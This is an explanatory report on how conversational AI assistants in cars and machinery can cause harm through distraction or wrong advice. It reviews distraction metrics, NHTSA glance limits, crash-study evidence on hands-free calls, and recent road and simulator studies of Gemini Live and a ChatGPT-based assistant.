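# Evaluating conversational AI assistants used while driving or operating machinery

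## How an assistant's advice can lead to an accident

A conversational assistant is a computer system that answers spoken or typed questions in everyday language. Today's assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Some assistants can also operate functions of a vehicle or machine. Drivers use them to find restaurants, send messages and learn what a warning light means, and maintenance workers use them to work out why a pump is running hot. These people may act on a reply within seconds, during a dangerous task.

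In an invented example, a driver is doing 110 km/h on a motorway when a red light comes on, showing an exclamation mark inside a circle. She asks her assistant what it means. It replies that the parking brake is slightly on, and that she should release it fully and carry on. The reply sounds certain but is incomplete. On many cars the same light can mean either that the parking brake is on or that the brake fluid is low, and if it stays on with the parking brake off, the driver should stop. She presses the release and drives on to her exit, where the brake pedal sinks when she presses it.

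The conversation itself could have harmed her before the advice did. At that speed a car covers about 30 metres a second, so it travels more than 350 metres during a twelve-second exchange, while part of her attention is on wording a question and following the reply. In psychology, a task's cognitive load is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that it takes up. Talking adds to the load of driving even when the driver's hands stay on the wheel and her eyes stay on the road. Even a perfect answer does not prevent harm caused by this loss of attention.

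Bad content can cause harm without any distraction, when an answer is wrong or incomplete and the person follows it. The answer may be a hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. For example, an assistant might tell a driver to hold the brake release for ten seconds to "reset" the light, when no such procedure exists. The answer that the driver in the example received had a less conspicuous fault, because it matched part of the manual but left out the warning that goes with it.

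The two kinds of harm also affect each other. A driver who is busy with traffic is less able to question what she hears, and an answer that includes every warning takes longer to listen to. A designer who reduces one harm can therefore increase the other, and a test that measures only one will not detect the increase.

### From the question to the outcome

Between a bad answer and a crash lie several steps, and the sequence can stop at any of them.

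The sequence starts with the driver's question. She has glanced at the warning light for perhaps a second, and she may not mention that it is red or that the circle has brackets around it. These details help identify the light, because other lights on the dashboard also contain an exclamation mark. The assistant may then give a right, wrong or incomplete answer, ask a question such as whether the parking brake is on, or decline to answer.

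The driver may then believe the answer, doubt it, or treat it as a guess to check later. A smooth, confident voice gives her little help in judging whether the answer is right. Researchers call acting on wrong advice overreliance, and it is common. Her belief may not affect what she does, since she may have decided to pull over anyway or have nowhere to do so. In the example, the harmful action hardly looks like an action because she just keeps driving.

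The driver then has a chance to recover if the light stays on after she presses the release, a passenger objects, or the pedal feels soft at the first gentle braking. Carmakers can also build in such chances. Dnistran reports in *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq* that the assistant General Motors is preparing will pass a question to a human advisor when it has no clear answer. That would help a driver whose assistant is visibly stuck, but not the driver in the example, whose assistant had a very clear answer.

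The outcome depends on traffic, weather and luck as well. The same mistake can end in a repair bill or in a collision.

An assistant's error rate describes only one of these steps. If 5% of its answers are wrong, far fewer than 5% of its conversations will end in an accident, because most errors concern harmless topics such as restaurants, and most of the others cause no harm. But a low error rate doesn't show that an assistant is safe if its errors cluster in questions about topics such as brakes. Calculating an accident rate from an error rate would require an estimate for every step in between.

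### How an assistant produces an answer

A spoken question passes through several pieces of software, and each can introduce an error of its own.

Speech recognition turns sound into text, though some newer systems feed the audio to the model directly. Road noise, an accent or a child talking in the back can cause the system to get a word wrong, and one wrong word can lead to the wrong advice. For example, "the brake light is on" and "the brake light is out" call for different advice. The driver may never find out which words the system recognized.

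The language model then composes a reply by predicting likely next words, one piece at a time. It produces true and false sentences by the same process, so a hallucination sounds like any other answer. If the model relies only on its training, it may also describe cars in general when the driver needs information about her own car.

Developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to tie answers to a particular car. The system first fetches passages from a document, such as a manual, and the model answers from them. Typically, the software cuts the manual into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's input. Agnihotri (2026) explains in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* that Google's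 assistant, Gemini, draws on owner's manuals that carmakers supply, though coverage varies by brand and model.

Retrieving text from a manual makes an assistant less likely to make up an answer, but it can introduce other errors. A search for brake fluid may return the page on the parking brake, or a page from the manual for a different trim level. If the system splits the manual between a procedure and its warning box, the assistant may retrieve the procedure without the warning.

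*Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) shows how much accuracy depends on the search method. The test used 534 multiple-choice questions about faults in motors, turbines and similar machines. Each search method picked answers by finding similar questions whose answers it already had, without using a language model. Two methods that match keywords got 56% and 59% right, a search by meaning got 71%, and a mixture of keywords and meaning got 73%. These figures do not carry over to car manuals, but accuracy there very likely depends on the search method too. The paper also notes that irrelevant or conflicting passages can confuse a model that receives them.

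Some assistants also read live data from the vehicle. Dnistran reports that the GM assistant will have access to tyre pressure, charging status and projected range. Such data could help when a driver's question is vague, because software that can read the brake-fluid sensor does not have to infer which fault she means. An assistant on a phone usually has only her description. Paul Waatti, an analyst quoted in Carscoops' *Your Car's New AI Assistant Is Very Friendly*, draws the same contrast between a generic chatbot and one with access to the car's state.

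When the driver wants something done, the model issues a tool call, a short structured instruction that other software carries out, such as "defroster, on". In Agnihotri's example, a driver remarks that it is foggy and freezing, and Gemini turns up the heat and starts the defroster. The model can call the wrong function, choose the wrong setting, or confirm an action that never happened. The request may also come from the wrong person. GMC, the GM truck brand, acknowledges on its support page *Google Gemini* that Gemini cannot distinguish the driver from a passenger.

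An assistant that can operate the defroster is still far from driving the car. A person hears its advice and then steers, brakes or picks up a spanner. An automated driving system does the steering and braking itself, so it can crash without anyone having believed any advice, and testing it is a separate subject. The two are easy to confuse, and General Motors (GM) announced conversational AI and "eyes-off" driving together in October 2025.

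The last step is the spoken reply. A driver can't skim it or look back over it, and can easily miss what comes at the end. Google encourages drivers to interrupt Gemini Live, its mode for free-flowing conversation, with follow-up questions. If the model puts a warning in its final sentence and the driver interrupts before then, she won't hear it, but anyone scoring the written transcript will count the answer as complete. A lost connection can also cut a reply short; GMC, for example, promises only limited functions offline.

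### Why advice at the wheel differs from advice at a desk

A driver who asks a chatbot about a brake light has a few seconds before the next exit to judge the answer, with only the attention she can spare from driving. If the advice has several steps, she must also remember them. Someone who asks the same question at home can read the answer twice, open the manual, and ask a neighbour.

A driver usually cannot check the assistant's source, partly by design. Apple tells developers of assistants for CarPlay, the system that puts iPhone apps on a car's screen, to make voice the main way of interacting. Its rules also say "don't show text or imagery in response to queries", as quoted in iDrop News' *iOS 26.4 Opens CarPlay to ChatGPT and Gemini*. AppleInsider's *AI agents are coming to CarPlay but they're not getting the keys* explains that Apple also limits such apps to three levels of screens.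 These rules make good sense as protection against distraction, but they also remove the quoted passage, page number and picture of the warning light that a careful reader would use to catch a mistake.

In Apple's *Clarification and disambiguation in voice-only mode*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a developer asks whether speech alone is enough when an assistant needs to clarify a request. An Apple engineer recommends a standard voice screen that can show text and an animated image for states the developer has defined in advance. Apple's *Rev up your CarPlay app* (2026), a talk for developers, adds that this screen can have up to two action buttons in iOS 27. The screen has room for a short question such as "Which light do you mean?" but hardly enough for a page of the manual.

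People who follow an assistant's advice while driving or operating machinery may also take actions they can't undo, such as missing an exit or opening a valve on a pressurised line, whereas someone at a desk can delete a bad paragraph. Not every question asked in a car leads to such an action. In a sample exchange from Google, a driver with a low garage asks how to stop the trunk from opening all the way, and Gemini reads out a procedure "according to your car's manual": set the trunk to the right height by hand, then hold the button for three seconds. She will do this while parked, and if the answer is wrong she can look it up. The risk is very different when a driver uses the same assistant and manual at 110 km/h.

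### Where people use these assistants in late 2026

Phones have brought assistants into the largest variety of cars. Siri was the only assistant Apple allowed in CarPlay until iOS 26.4, which added a category for voice-based conversational apps. Hall (2026) reports in *Apple CarPlay finally gets Gemini in a long-awaited update* that Gemini began rolling out worldwide in CarPlay in November. Gemini was already available on Android Auto, the equivalent for Android phones. Google added a feature called Personal Intelligence there in October, and cars that run Google's software themselves would follow in the coming months, Bonifacic (2026) writes in *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*.

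Carmakers are also building assistants into the dashboard. In April, Gemini began reaching new and existing US cars with Google's built-in software. GM (2026) counted about 4 million of its US vehicles as eligible, and it advertises the service to landscapers, service technicians and long-haul drivers as well as families. GM's own assistant is due in the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq in the coming months. Rivian added one to its older and newer vehicles in May, according to Ars Technica's *Rivian adds a new onboard AI assistant to its latest software update* (2026). BMW's *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction* announced one for the iX3, based on Amazon's Alexa+ technology and starting in Germany and the US. Kelley Blue Book's *BMW adds natural language personal assistant* lists Mercedes and Volkswagen among the makers with something similar.

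Drivers will probably use assistants more, because carmakers want them to. Carscoops reports that GM's software and subscription revenue is on course for $10.5 billion this year and that carmakers see friendly assistants as a way to sell more. AppleInsider's *Siri AI changed how I use my iPhone while driving* (2026) describes just one driver, who used to limit himself to podcasts and navigation and now uses the phone for more things at the wheel. If drivers hold many more conversations with assistants, the total harm can rise even if each conversation becomes safer.

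It is harder to count how many factories use assistants. Damarla and Zhu list a voice and image assistant that guides assembly-line workers, a system that connects a model to a plant's live sensor data, and tools that help diagnose faulty machines. Most of these come from research papers, so they are better evidence of what factories could use than of how many use them now. Damarla and Zhu judge that language models in control rooms currently work best as a backup to the operator. They warn that a wrong answer may mislead the people who run and maintain the equipment.

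Car companies also give warnings, which seem inconsistent with their advertising. GM describes its coming assistant as having "encyclopedic knowledge of every part, system, and component" in the vehicle. The assistant will explain warning lights, and Dnistran writes that it makes the user's manual redundant. Yet the manual is important enough that GM listed up to 5,485 vehicles in a recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, because their radios might not have been set to download the electronic version.

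Google offers answers straight from the car's manual, but *Chat with Gemini in your car*, its help page for Android Auto, warns that Gemini can hallucinate and that drivers should not rely on it for "safety-related matters while operating the vehicle". Google gives much the same advice for cars with built-in software. The warning is honest but hard to follow, because a driver who asks what a red dashboard light means does not yet know whether her question bears on safety.

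## How driver distraction is measured

Researchers can only measure distraction through its effects: slower reactions, glances away from the road, drifting in the lane, and the effort that drivers report afterwards. NHTSA distinguishes visual distraction (eyes off the road), manual distraction (hands off the wheel) and cognitive distraction (mind off the driving). A voice assistant mostly causes cognitive distraction, which is the hardest to observe.

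These instruments do not record anything about the advice. A driver told that a red brake warning light is harmless could get the same scores as one told to stop.

### The Detection Response Task

In the Detection Response Task (DRT), a driver presses a button whenever she feels a small vibration or sees a small light. If a conversation takes up her attention, she presses later or not at all. The international standards body ISO standardized the test because existing methods mostly measured demands on the eyes, and none isolated the cognitive load of using a voice system.

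ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016) describes three versions of the detection-response task. The driver responds to a small red light on a stalk attached to her head, a light in front of her, or a small vibrating device she wears. Vibration is better suited to tasks that involve a screen, because a driver who looks down may miss a light on the dashboard even when her mental load is low.

A new signal starts at random intervals of 3 to 5 seconds, so the driver can't settle into a rhythm. It lasts up to one second and stops if she presses the button. A press counts as a hit if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts, because a faster press is too early to be a reaction. Researchers then calculate the miss rate, which is the share of signals without a hit, and the average response time for the hits.

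Researchers have to read response times together with the share of signals missed, because a missed signal has no response time. Suppose a driver answers all ten signals while driving in silence, taking 0.6 seconds each time. During a difficult conversation she answers only five of ten, again in 0.6 seconds each. Her average response time is unchanged, although she missed half the signals.

In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested drivers on public roads in Maryland. Each driver wore a vibrator on the collarbone and a switch on the left middle finger to respond to each vibration. Drivers missed 29% of these signals while following directions on the car's screen and 43% during hands-free phone calls. Response times did not differ significantly between the two tasks, so anyone looking only at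 response times might have concluded that the calls were no more distracting than the directions.

The DRT can also overstate cognitive load. Because the driver responds by pressing a button, a task that keeps her fingers busy will slow her responses even if it needs little thought. ISO advises caution with any task that needs one or more manual inputs a second. It also warns that DRT scores do not translate directly into crash risk. For example, a driver who watches a pedestrian for several seconds may have a low cognitive load and still be in great danger.

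### Eye tracking and the limits on glances

The drivers in the Maryland study also wore glasses that recorded their gaze 100 times a second and filmed the view ahead. Software marked the moments when a driver looked at the car's screen, and researchers checked the video frame by frame. They discarded glances shorter than 100 milliseconds and any the driver made while stopping the car.

Researchers use recordings of a driver's eye movements to calculate the length of each glance and the total eyes-off-road time (TEORT), the summed duration of all glances away from the road during one task. The results depend on which glances they count. If they count only glances at the screen, for example, they leave out a look down at a phone on the seat. Eye tracking also can't detect distraction in a driver who stares straight ahead while thinking about something else.

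Two organisations have set widely used, voluntary limits for these measures. In 2013, NHTSA recommended that drivers be able to complete a task with glances of no more than 2 seconds and a total eyes-off-road time of no more than 12 seconds. The carmakers' association, then called the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, had earlier set the same limit for a single glance but allowed a total of 20 seconds.

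The 2-second limit still allows much longer single glances. NHTSA tests a task on 24 people, and at least 21 of them must have an average glance of 2 seconds or less, with no more than 15% of their glances longer than that. A driver who makes nine glances of 0.6 seconds and one of 6 seconds would pass, because her average is 1.1 seconds, only 10% of her glances are long, and her total is 11.4 seconds. At 110 km/h, she would travel more than 180 metres during the long glance. This weakness matters because later analyses linked real crashes and near-crashes more strongly to single long glances than to TEORT.

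### Where 12 and 20 seconds come from

Both totals are based on tuning a car radio by hand. The Alliance reasoned that a new task should be no more distracting than tuning a radio, which drivers have long done. It used 85th percentile values, which 85% of drivers do not exceed. These were 1.9 seconds per glance in one study from the 1980s and 9.4 glances per task in another. The Alliance rounded them to 2 seconds and 10 glances, then multiplied them to get 20 seconds.

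NHTSA accepted the reasoning but found a statistical error. Few drivers take both unusually long glances and unusually many of them, and those who take longer glances may take fewer. Multiplying the two 85th percentiles therefore gives a total that far more than 85% of drivers stay under. NHTSA recalculated the total by multiplying one high value by one average value. It could do this in three ways with the old data, which gave 10.3, 13.5 and 13.1 seconds, or 12.3 on average.

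It also measured the total directly. The 85th percentile was 12.0 seconds on the first attempt among 90 people tuning a radio in a driving simulator, and 12.1 seconds among 43 people on a test track.

Twelve seconds is roughly the time slower drivers spend looking away to tune a radio, not the point at which driving becomes dangerous. Carmakers objected that NHTSA had not shown tasks above 12 seconds to be less safe, and the Alliance noted that the 85th percentile ranged from 8.1 to 17.6 seconds depending on the car. A safety group wanted the 8-second limit that Japanese carmakers use. NHTSA replied that the Japanese limit applies to the average driver and would be about 10.5 seconds at the 85th percentile.

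NHTSA defended its 12-second limit on total eyes-off-road time mainly by arguing that risk rises the longer drivers look away, whatever the exact relationship between the two. This is a good reason to have a limit, but it does not explain why the limit should be 12 seconds rather than 10 or 15. According to Monk and colleagues, no one has directly linked total eyes-off-road time to a higher crash risk.

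### Why the limits fit voice badly

Total eyes-off-road time (TEORT) adds up every glance away from the road, however long the task lasts. A driver who talks to an assistant for three minutes and glances at the screen for 0.8 seconds every ten seconds has a total of 14.4 seconds. She fails NHTSA's test, though she watched the road for 92% of the time. Another driver, who spends 15 seconds on a touchscreen menu and looks away for 11 of them, passes despite watching the road for only 27% of the time.

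Monk and colleagues discount long total times looking away from the road for voice tasks, because drivers can break these tasks up with long looks at the road. This is a reasonable point, but the total is still informative. NHTSA notes that a mildly distracting task can add as much risk as a more demanding one if drivers do it often enough or for long enough. The percentage of time spent looking away would hide this if reported alone, since it could be the same for a ten-minute conversation as for a ten-second one. It would be better to report the total, the percentage and the longest glance together.

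NHTSA did not intend these limits for conversations. The 2013 guidelines cover built-in devices that drivers look at and operate by hand, and they exclude tasks done by voice. NHTSA (2016) proposed a second set for phones and other portable devices, again only for screens and buttons, and a third set was to cover voice. No voice guidelines had appeared by January 2026, when Monk and colleagues published. NHTSA's later *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction* announced that the agency would seek approval for a study of modern voice systems. Researchers therefore apply the visual limits to voice tasks.

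In 2013 NHTSA thought a test of voice systems would probably combine a detection task like the DRT with glance measurement, and it planned to base the pass mark on radio tuning again. It also considered testing how accurately systems recognise speech, but suggested that market pressure might make such a test unnecessary. The speech recognition test would not have checked whether a system's answers were true.

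### Steering, speed and drivers' own ratings

Simulators and instrumented cars can record lane position and speed many times a second. Researchers usually report the standard deviation of each. More variation in lane position suggests that the driver has less control. These measures require no extra task and no sensors on the driver, but they are hard to interpret. A driver who slows down during a conversation may be losing track of her speed or sensibly giving herself more time. NHTSA left lane-keeping out of its acceptance tests because it had no established link to crash risk.

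Some studies add bodily signs of effort, and NHTSA (2026) plans to record pupil size and heart-rate variability alongside the DRT.

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure distraction. The most common is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers average the six ratings, sometimes giving more weight to those that mattered most to the participant. Monk and colleagues used a simplified version with five-point scales and added three questions about distraction.

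Drivers can report that a system annoyed them, but not a hazard they never noticed. In a commentary on NHTSA's planned study, Consumer Reports (2026) recommended collecting drivers' ratings partly because comparing them with objective measures could identify tasks that feel manageable but are not.

### What researchers compare a task with

To interpret a miss rate of 43%, researchers need to know how the same drivers perform with no other task and under a very heavy load.

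The low end is "just driving". ISO requires a baseline in which people do the DRT while driving with no other task, and in a simulator they must drive the same scenario with and without the task being tested. Consumer Reports noticed that the public description of NHTSA's planned study mentioned no such baseline. Without one, the study could show that talking is better than using a touchscreen, but not how much worse either is than just driving. In the Maryland study's baseline, drivers had to follow a map on the screen, so it was not quite "just driving".

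To create a high mental workload, researchers often use the operation span task (OSPAN). The driver hears a sum such as "6/3 + 1 = 3", says whether it is true or false, and then hears a short word to remember. After two to five rounds, the driver repeats the words in order. Drivers in the Maryland study missed 52% of DRT signals during OSPAN, compared with 43% on hands-free calls. NHTSA has also used the n-back task, in which people hear a series of digits and repeat the one they heard a set number of places earlier.

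These reference tasks make studies easier to compare, but they don't show how much demand on a driver is acceptable. Hardly anyone would choose to do OSPAN while driving on a motorway, so an assistant that is less demanding than OSPAN could still be too demanding to use there.

The University of Utah and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, used a workload scale to compare voice systems from six carmakers. Listening to an audiobook is in category 1 on this scale, and composing replies to messages is in category 3. Ratings in the foundation's *Mental Workload of Common Voice-Based Vehicle Interactions across Six Different Vehicle Systems* (2014) ranged from 1.7 for Toyota's system to 3.7 for Chevrolet's.

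Time and errors seemed to explain why some systems were more distracting than others. Choosing music took 22 seconds with Toyota's system and 43 with Chevrolet's, and the six systems ranked in the same order for errors as for distraction. A system with more steps and fewer mistakes was less distracting than one with fewer steps and more mistakes. Six systems are too few to separate the effect of errors from that of time, since errors also make a task longer. Even so, a mistake by the system clearly takes up attention, because the driver has to notice it and try again. Consumer Reports warns that studies using well-practised drivers are likely to understate this effect.

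Drivers' ratings of a system can differ from its performance. In the same research, drivers liked the Mercedes system least, but its distraction score was in the middle of the range because it was accurate when they used the right commands.

### Does hands-free talking cause crashes?

The AAA Foundation summed up its findings by warning that "hands-free" doesn't mean "risk-free". Most experiments support part of that argument, that talking takes attention from driving. David Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah have found this repeatedly. A 2018 review by Caird and colleagues, cited by Monk and colleagues, pooled many experiments and found that conversation moderately slows reactions to hazards and makes drivers miss more objects at the edge of their view. Talking to a passenger had about the same effect as talking on the phone.

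Crash data give different results. In a naturalistic driving study, volunteers drive as they normally would for months in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Researchers then compare what drivers were doing in video clips from just before crashes and near-crashes with what they were doing in clips of ordinary driving. If drivers were on the phone in 8% of the clips in each group, the odds ratio is 1 and the data show no link between phone use and crashes or near-crashes.

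These studies did find that looking at a device and typing on it are dangerous. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported in 2013 that texting doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash and took drivers' eyes off the road for an average of 23.3 seconds. But Monk and colleagues cite studies by Dingus, Fitch, Victor and others that found no increase in risk from conversation. Two of the paper's five authors work at Google, whose assistant they were testing, and one of those two, Gregory Fitch, led one of the naturalistic studies. But NHTSA had also found earlier that truck drivers on hands-free calls had no more crashes and near-crashes than average, though it had too little data to determine whether the same was true for hands-free calls in cars.

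The usual explanation is that drivers compensate. They may slow down, leave a bigger gap, or stop talking when traffic gets complicated. They have less freedom to do this in an experiment, because a researcher chooses the task and often its timing. Researchers also told the Maryland drivers to maintain the speed limit. This could explain why a conversation that harms performance in an experiment adds no crashes in everyday life.

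The idea that drivers compensate for the distraction of calls by adjusting their driving is still a hypothesis. The lack of extra crashes can't be evidence for it, because that is what the hypothesis is meant to explain. A proper test would check whether drivers make these adjustments during calls, and whether the risk returns when a hazard appears too suddenly for the adjustments to help. Compensation also depends on drivers noticing that they are overloaded, which they don't always do.

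Other explanations fit the same facts. NHTSA suggests that talking keeps truck drivers awake on monotonous roads, which could offset some of the harm. Ordinary safety margins may also absorb small delays. In the Maryland study, even OSPAN lengthened the average response by only about 0.15 seconds. If a driver at 110 km/h braked that much later, the car would travel less than five metres further, and a two-second gap is about 60 metres. Missed signals are more worrying, but a driver who misses a faint buzz may still notice a lorry's brake lights.

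The crash studies may also have missed a real effect. Crashes are rare, and NHTSA acknowledged that its main early source, the 100-Car Study, recorded very few of them among a limited group of drivers. If drivers spent 5% of their time on hands-free calls and calls raised the risk by 30%, about six of every 100 crashes would involve a call, instead of the five expected if calls had no effect. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 100 crashes, and detecting it reliably would take around 2,000. Researchers get larger numbers by adding near-crashes, in which someone reacted in time. If talking makes drivers react too late, its effect could be weaker in near-crashes than in crashes.

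Comparing the risk during calls with the average risk can understate the danger of talking, because drivers choose when to call. If they call on quiet, straight roads where the risk is half the average, and talking raises that risk by 50%, their risk during calls is still only three-quarters of the average, so talking would appear to protect them. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each crash with ordinary driving by the same person on a similar road in similar traffic, but they can't match everything that makes a driver think it's safe to call.

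The measured risk of an activity depends on the kind of driving it is compared with. Average driving includes people who are texting, eating or half asleep. If drivers spend a fifth of their time on activities that double their risk, average driving is 20% more dangerous than attentive driving. An activity that raises risk by 20% over attentive driving will then appear to add no risk when compared with the average. Comparing the activity only with alert driving, free of other tasks, would show the increase.

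Some of these objections are stronger than others. The crash studies readily detected the effect of texting, so they would probably have detected an equally large effect of talking. A large increase in risk from ordinary hands-free calls is therefore unlikely. A small increase is still possible, and it could cause many crashes. If drivers talked for 10% of their time on the road and their risk was 20% higher while talking, total crashes would rise by 2%. In the United States, where police reported 5.4 million crashes in 2010, that would be roughly 100,000 more crashes a year.

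The evidence on phone calls is also an uncertain guide to assistants. Calls range from light conversation to heated argument, and NHTSA expects their demands to differ widely. More importantly, a driver can put off a call until the road is clear, which may explain much of why calls look safe. A driver who asks an assistant about a red dashboard light that comes on at 110 km/h has not chosen the moment, and she may feel that her question can't wait.

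## What studies of drivers talking to language models have found

Few researchers have yet tested drivers who are talking to a language model. In the most relevant experiment, Monk and colleagues compared Google's Gemini Live with phone calls on public roads in Maryland. They concluded that the two are about equally demanding and that this supports the safe use of such assistants in cars. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second. Other researchers have mostly used simulators to test whether an assistant can steady a driver, keep her awake or persuade her not to look at her phone.

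### Gemini Live on public roads

Monk and colleagues recruited 32 drivers aged 18 to 60 and excluded six, for reasons such as poor driving, leaving early or equipment failure. They aimed for a final group of 24, with equal numbers of men and women in each of four age bands. All participants used a voice assistant at least three times a week, so the results don't cover people who are new to them.

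The route took about 72 minutes and had a top speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). The researchers avoided highways, kept stops to a minimum and chose starting times with little traffic. Drivers followed a map on the car's screen throughout, with spoken directions turned off, and did five tasks:

- following the map for five minutes and doing nothing else
- hands-free phone calls of about 90 seconds with an experimenter
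- single-turn exchanges with Gemini (one question and one reply), which lasted about 35 seconds
- multi-turn conversations with Gemini, which lasted just over two minutes on average
- the operation span task (OSPAN), with its sums and words to remember.

| Task | DRT signals missed | Average glance at the screen | Total eyes-off-road time | Average look at the road between glances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
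| Map only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Gemini, single-turn | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 3.9 s |
| Gemini, multi-turn | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 7.4 s |
| OSPAN | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 19.1 s |

Drivers missed about 50% more signals when they talked, whether to a person or to Gemini, than when they only followed the map. Their average response time was 0.89 seconds with the map alone, 0.99 during multi-turn conversations and 1.03 during OSPAN. Long conversations were no worse than short ones, with no trend in misses or response times over the first 14 exchanges or the first six minutes. The researchers had too little data to analyze longer conversations.

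### Is Gemini as safe as a phone call?

The argument that talking to Gemini while driving is safe is based on two claims. The first is that it is about as demanding as a hands-free call, and the second is that hands-free calls have not raised the risk of a crash in naturalistic driving studies. The first claim depends on what "about as demanding" means, and the crash data behind the second may have missed a small effect.

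Monk and colleagues tested each pair of tasks for a difference and found none between Gemini and the calls. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this result does not show that the two are equivalent. They did not test for equivalence, which requires deciding beforehand how large a difference would be harmless, such as five percentage points of missed signals, and then testing whether the data rule out anything larger.

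The published figures allow a rough comparison between Gemini and calls. Drivers missed 1.4 points more signals in single-turn exchanges than on calls, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points fewer to 7 points more. The data therefore can't rule out an increase of five points, but they do rule out ten. Since calls added 14 points to the miss rate for the map, Gemini is unlikely to be much more demanding than a call, at least on quiet roads. The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the interval suggests, because the statistical model seems to allow for drivers who miss more signals in general, but not for differences in how much Gemini affects them.

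A single-turn exchange with Gemini is probably easier than OSPAN, but the study was too small to establish this. The gap in missed signals was almost eight points, and it was statistically significant until the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

Response times give weaker support, because no voice task differed significantly from OSPAN on this measure. The paper's table shows that calls and multi-turn conversations were significantly less demanding than OSPAN only in missed signals, although its discussion states that the difference was also significant in response times.

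The authors acknowledge that the DRT separates very easy tasks from very hard ones better than it separates moderate tasks from each other, and that they cannot rule out subtle or situation-dependent effects. These caveats fairly describe what the data show, but they are missing from the abstract, which contains the sentence about safe deployment.

### Glances and drivers' own ratings

Glances at the screen averaged far less than 2 seconds in every task. Only single-turn exchanges met NHTSA's 12-second limit on total eyes-off-road time. In multi-turn conversations, drivers looked away from the road for an average of 10.1 seconds in total, but too many of them exceeded the limit. Calls and both single-turn and multi-turn Gemini conversations met the carmakers' older 20-second limit.

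Single-turn exchanges passed mainly because they were short. Drivers looked at the screen for about 16% of a single-turn exchange and about 8% of a multi-turn conversation. One likely reason is that drivers had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini Live, and often once more to end it, which took up a larger share of a 35-second exchange than of a longer conversation.

In response to the longer totals, Monk and colleagues cite research suggesting that about six seconds of looking at the road between glances at the screen is enough for drivers to rebuild their picture of the traffic. In most tasks the average look at the road was longer than that, but in single-turn exchanges it was only 3.9 seconds. Single-turn exchanges therefore met the criterion for total glance time but not the one for recovery, while the reverse was true of long conversations. Monk and colleagues report this exception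 but still judge that the visual demand of all five tasks was too low to cause concern. Even with an average of 7.4 seconds, many looks at the road could have been shorter than six. And since the researchers seem to have coded only whether a driver was looking at the screen or elsewhere, some of the time counted as "on the road" may have been spent looking at mirrors or shop fronts.

The OSPAN results show that eye movements are a poor measure of mental effort. Drivers doing this task made the shortest glances at the screen and the longest looks at the road, yet they missed the most signals.

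On a scale from 1 to 5, drivers gave the mental demand of the map, the calls and Gemini a median rating of 1, and OSPAN 4.5. These ratings agree with the measurements only for OSPAN, although the researchers present the two as agreeing. Drivers missed at least 14 more signals in every hundred when they talked, but their ratings did not reflect this, which counts against the theory that drivers notice the load of a conversation and compensate for it. When the researchers asked directly whether Gemini took the same mental effort as a phone call, 11 drivers disagreed, and six of those found Gemini harder.

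### What the Maryland drivers did not have to do

Drivers chose their own topics or took one from a list of suggestions. None of them had to find out what a red light on the dashboard meant, remember a procedure with several steps, or act on an answer. When a lorry pulls out, a driver may find it harder to drop a conversation about her brakes than a chat about films.

Nobody scored Gemini's replies for accuracy. Drivers gave a median rating of 5 out of 5 to the statement that it had done what they asked, but they could hardly check its replies while driving. Their rating measures satisfaction, so a fluent wrong answer could have received the same score.

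The researchers also reviewed the video and excluded some trials, for reasons including a lost connection, a missed turn and unusually difficult traffic. They replaced each excluded trial with a practice run of the same task. This makes sense for measuring an ordinary conversation, but a missed turn may itself be a sign of distraction. Lost connections are also part of normal use, and they happened often enough on this route that the researchers listed them among the study's limitations.

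Some drivers had only ever given assistants single commands, and at first they talked over Gemini, which made it start a new reply before it had finished the last one. Most adapted during the practice rounds, which included about 18 minutes of multi-turn conversation on the road. Drivers who try the feature for the first time outside a study don't get this practice.

Drivers could not choose when to talk, which probably made the results look worse than they would in everyday use. The easy route probably made them look better. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

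Google employs two of the authors, paid for the study, helped to plan it, supplied a pre-release version of Gemini Live and took part in the decision to submit the paper. Its involvement makes an independent replication more valuable, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the authors published the figures that weaken their own conclusion. No replication appears to have been published by December 2026.

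### Steadier driving with ChatGPT

In a simulator experiment at Virginia Tech, people drove more steadily with a ChatGPT-based assistant than without one (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025, *ChatGPT on the Road*). The researchers had expected that constant conversation might distract drivers.

Forty people with an average age of 24 each drove straight ahead three times, for about 15 minutes each time, in a simulator that moves with the car. Each drive included four unpleasant events, such as a child running into the road or a driver behind honking aggressively. One drive had no assistant. In another, a recorded voice reacted to each event with a sympathetic remark. In the third, drivers heard the same remarks but could also talk freely with CARA, a GPT-4 assistant, by saying "Hey, CARA". A hidden operator played the remarks so that everyone heard the same ones.

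Drivers' lane deviation was 16% lower with CARA than with no assistant, their acceleration and braking varied 15% less, and their sideways acceleration varied 22% less. All three measures were also significantly better with CARA than with the recorded voice, so the sympathetic remarks alone do not explain the improvement. Chance is also unlikely to explain effects this strong, even though the researchers examined seven aspects of driving in three ways each, and a few of that many comparisons can come out significant by chance.

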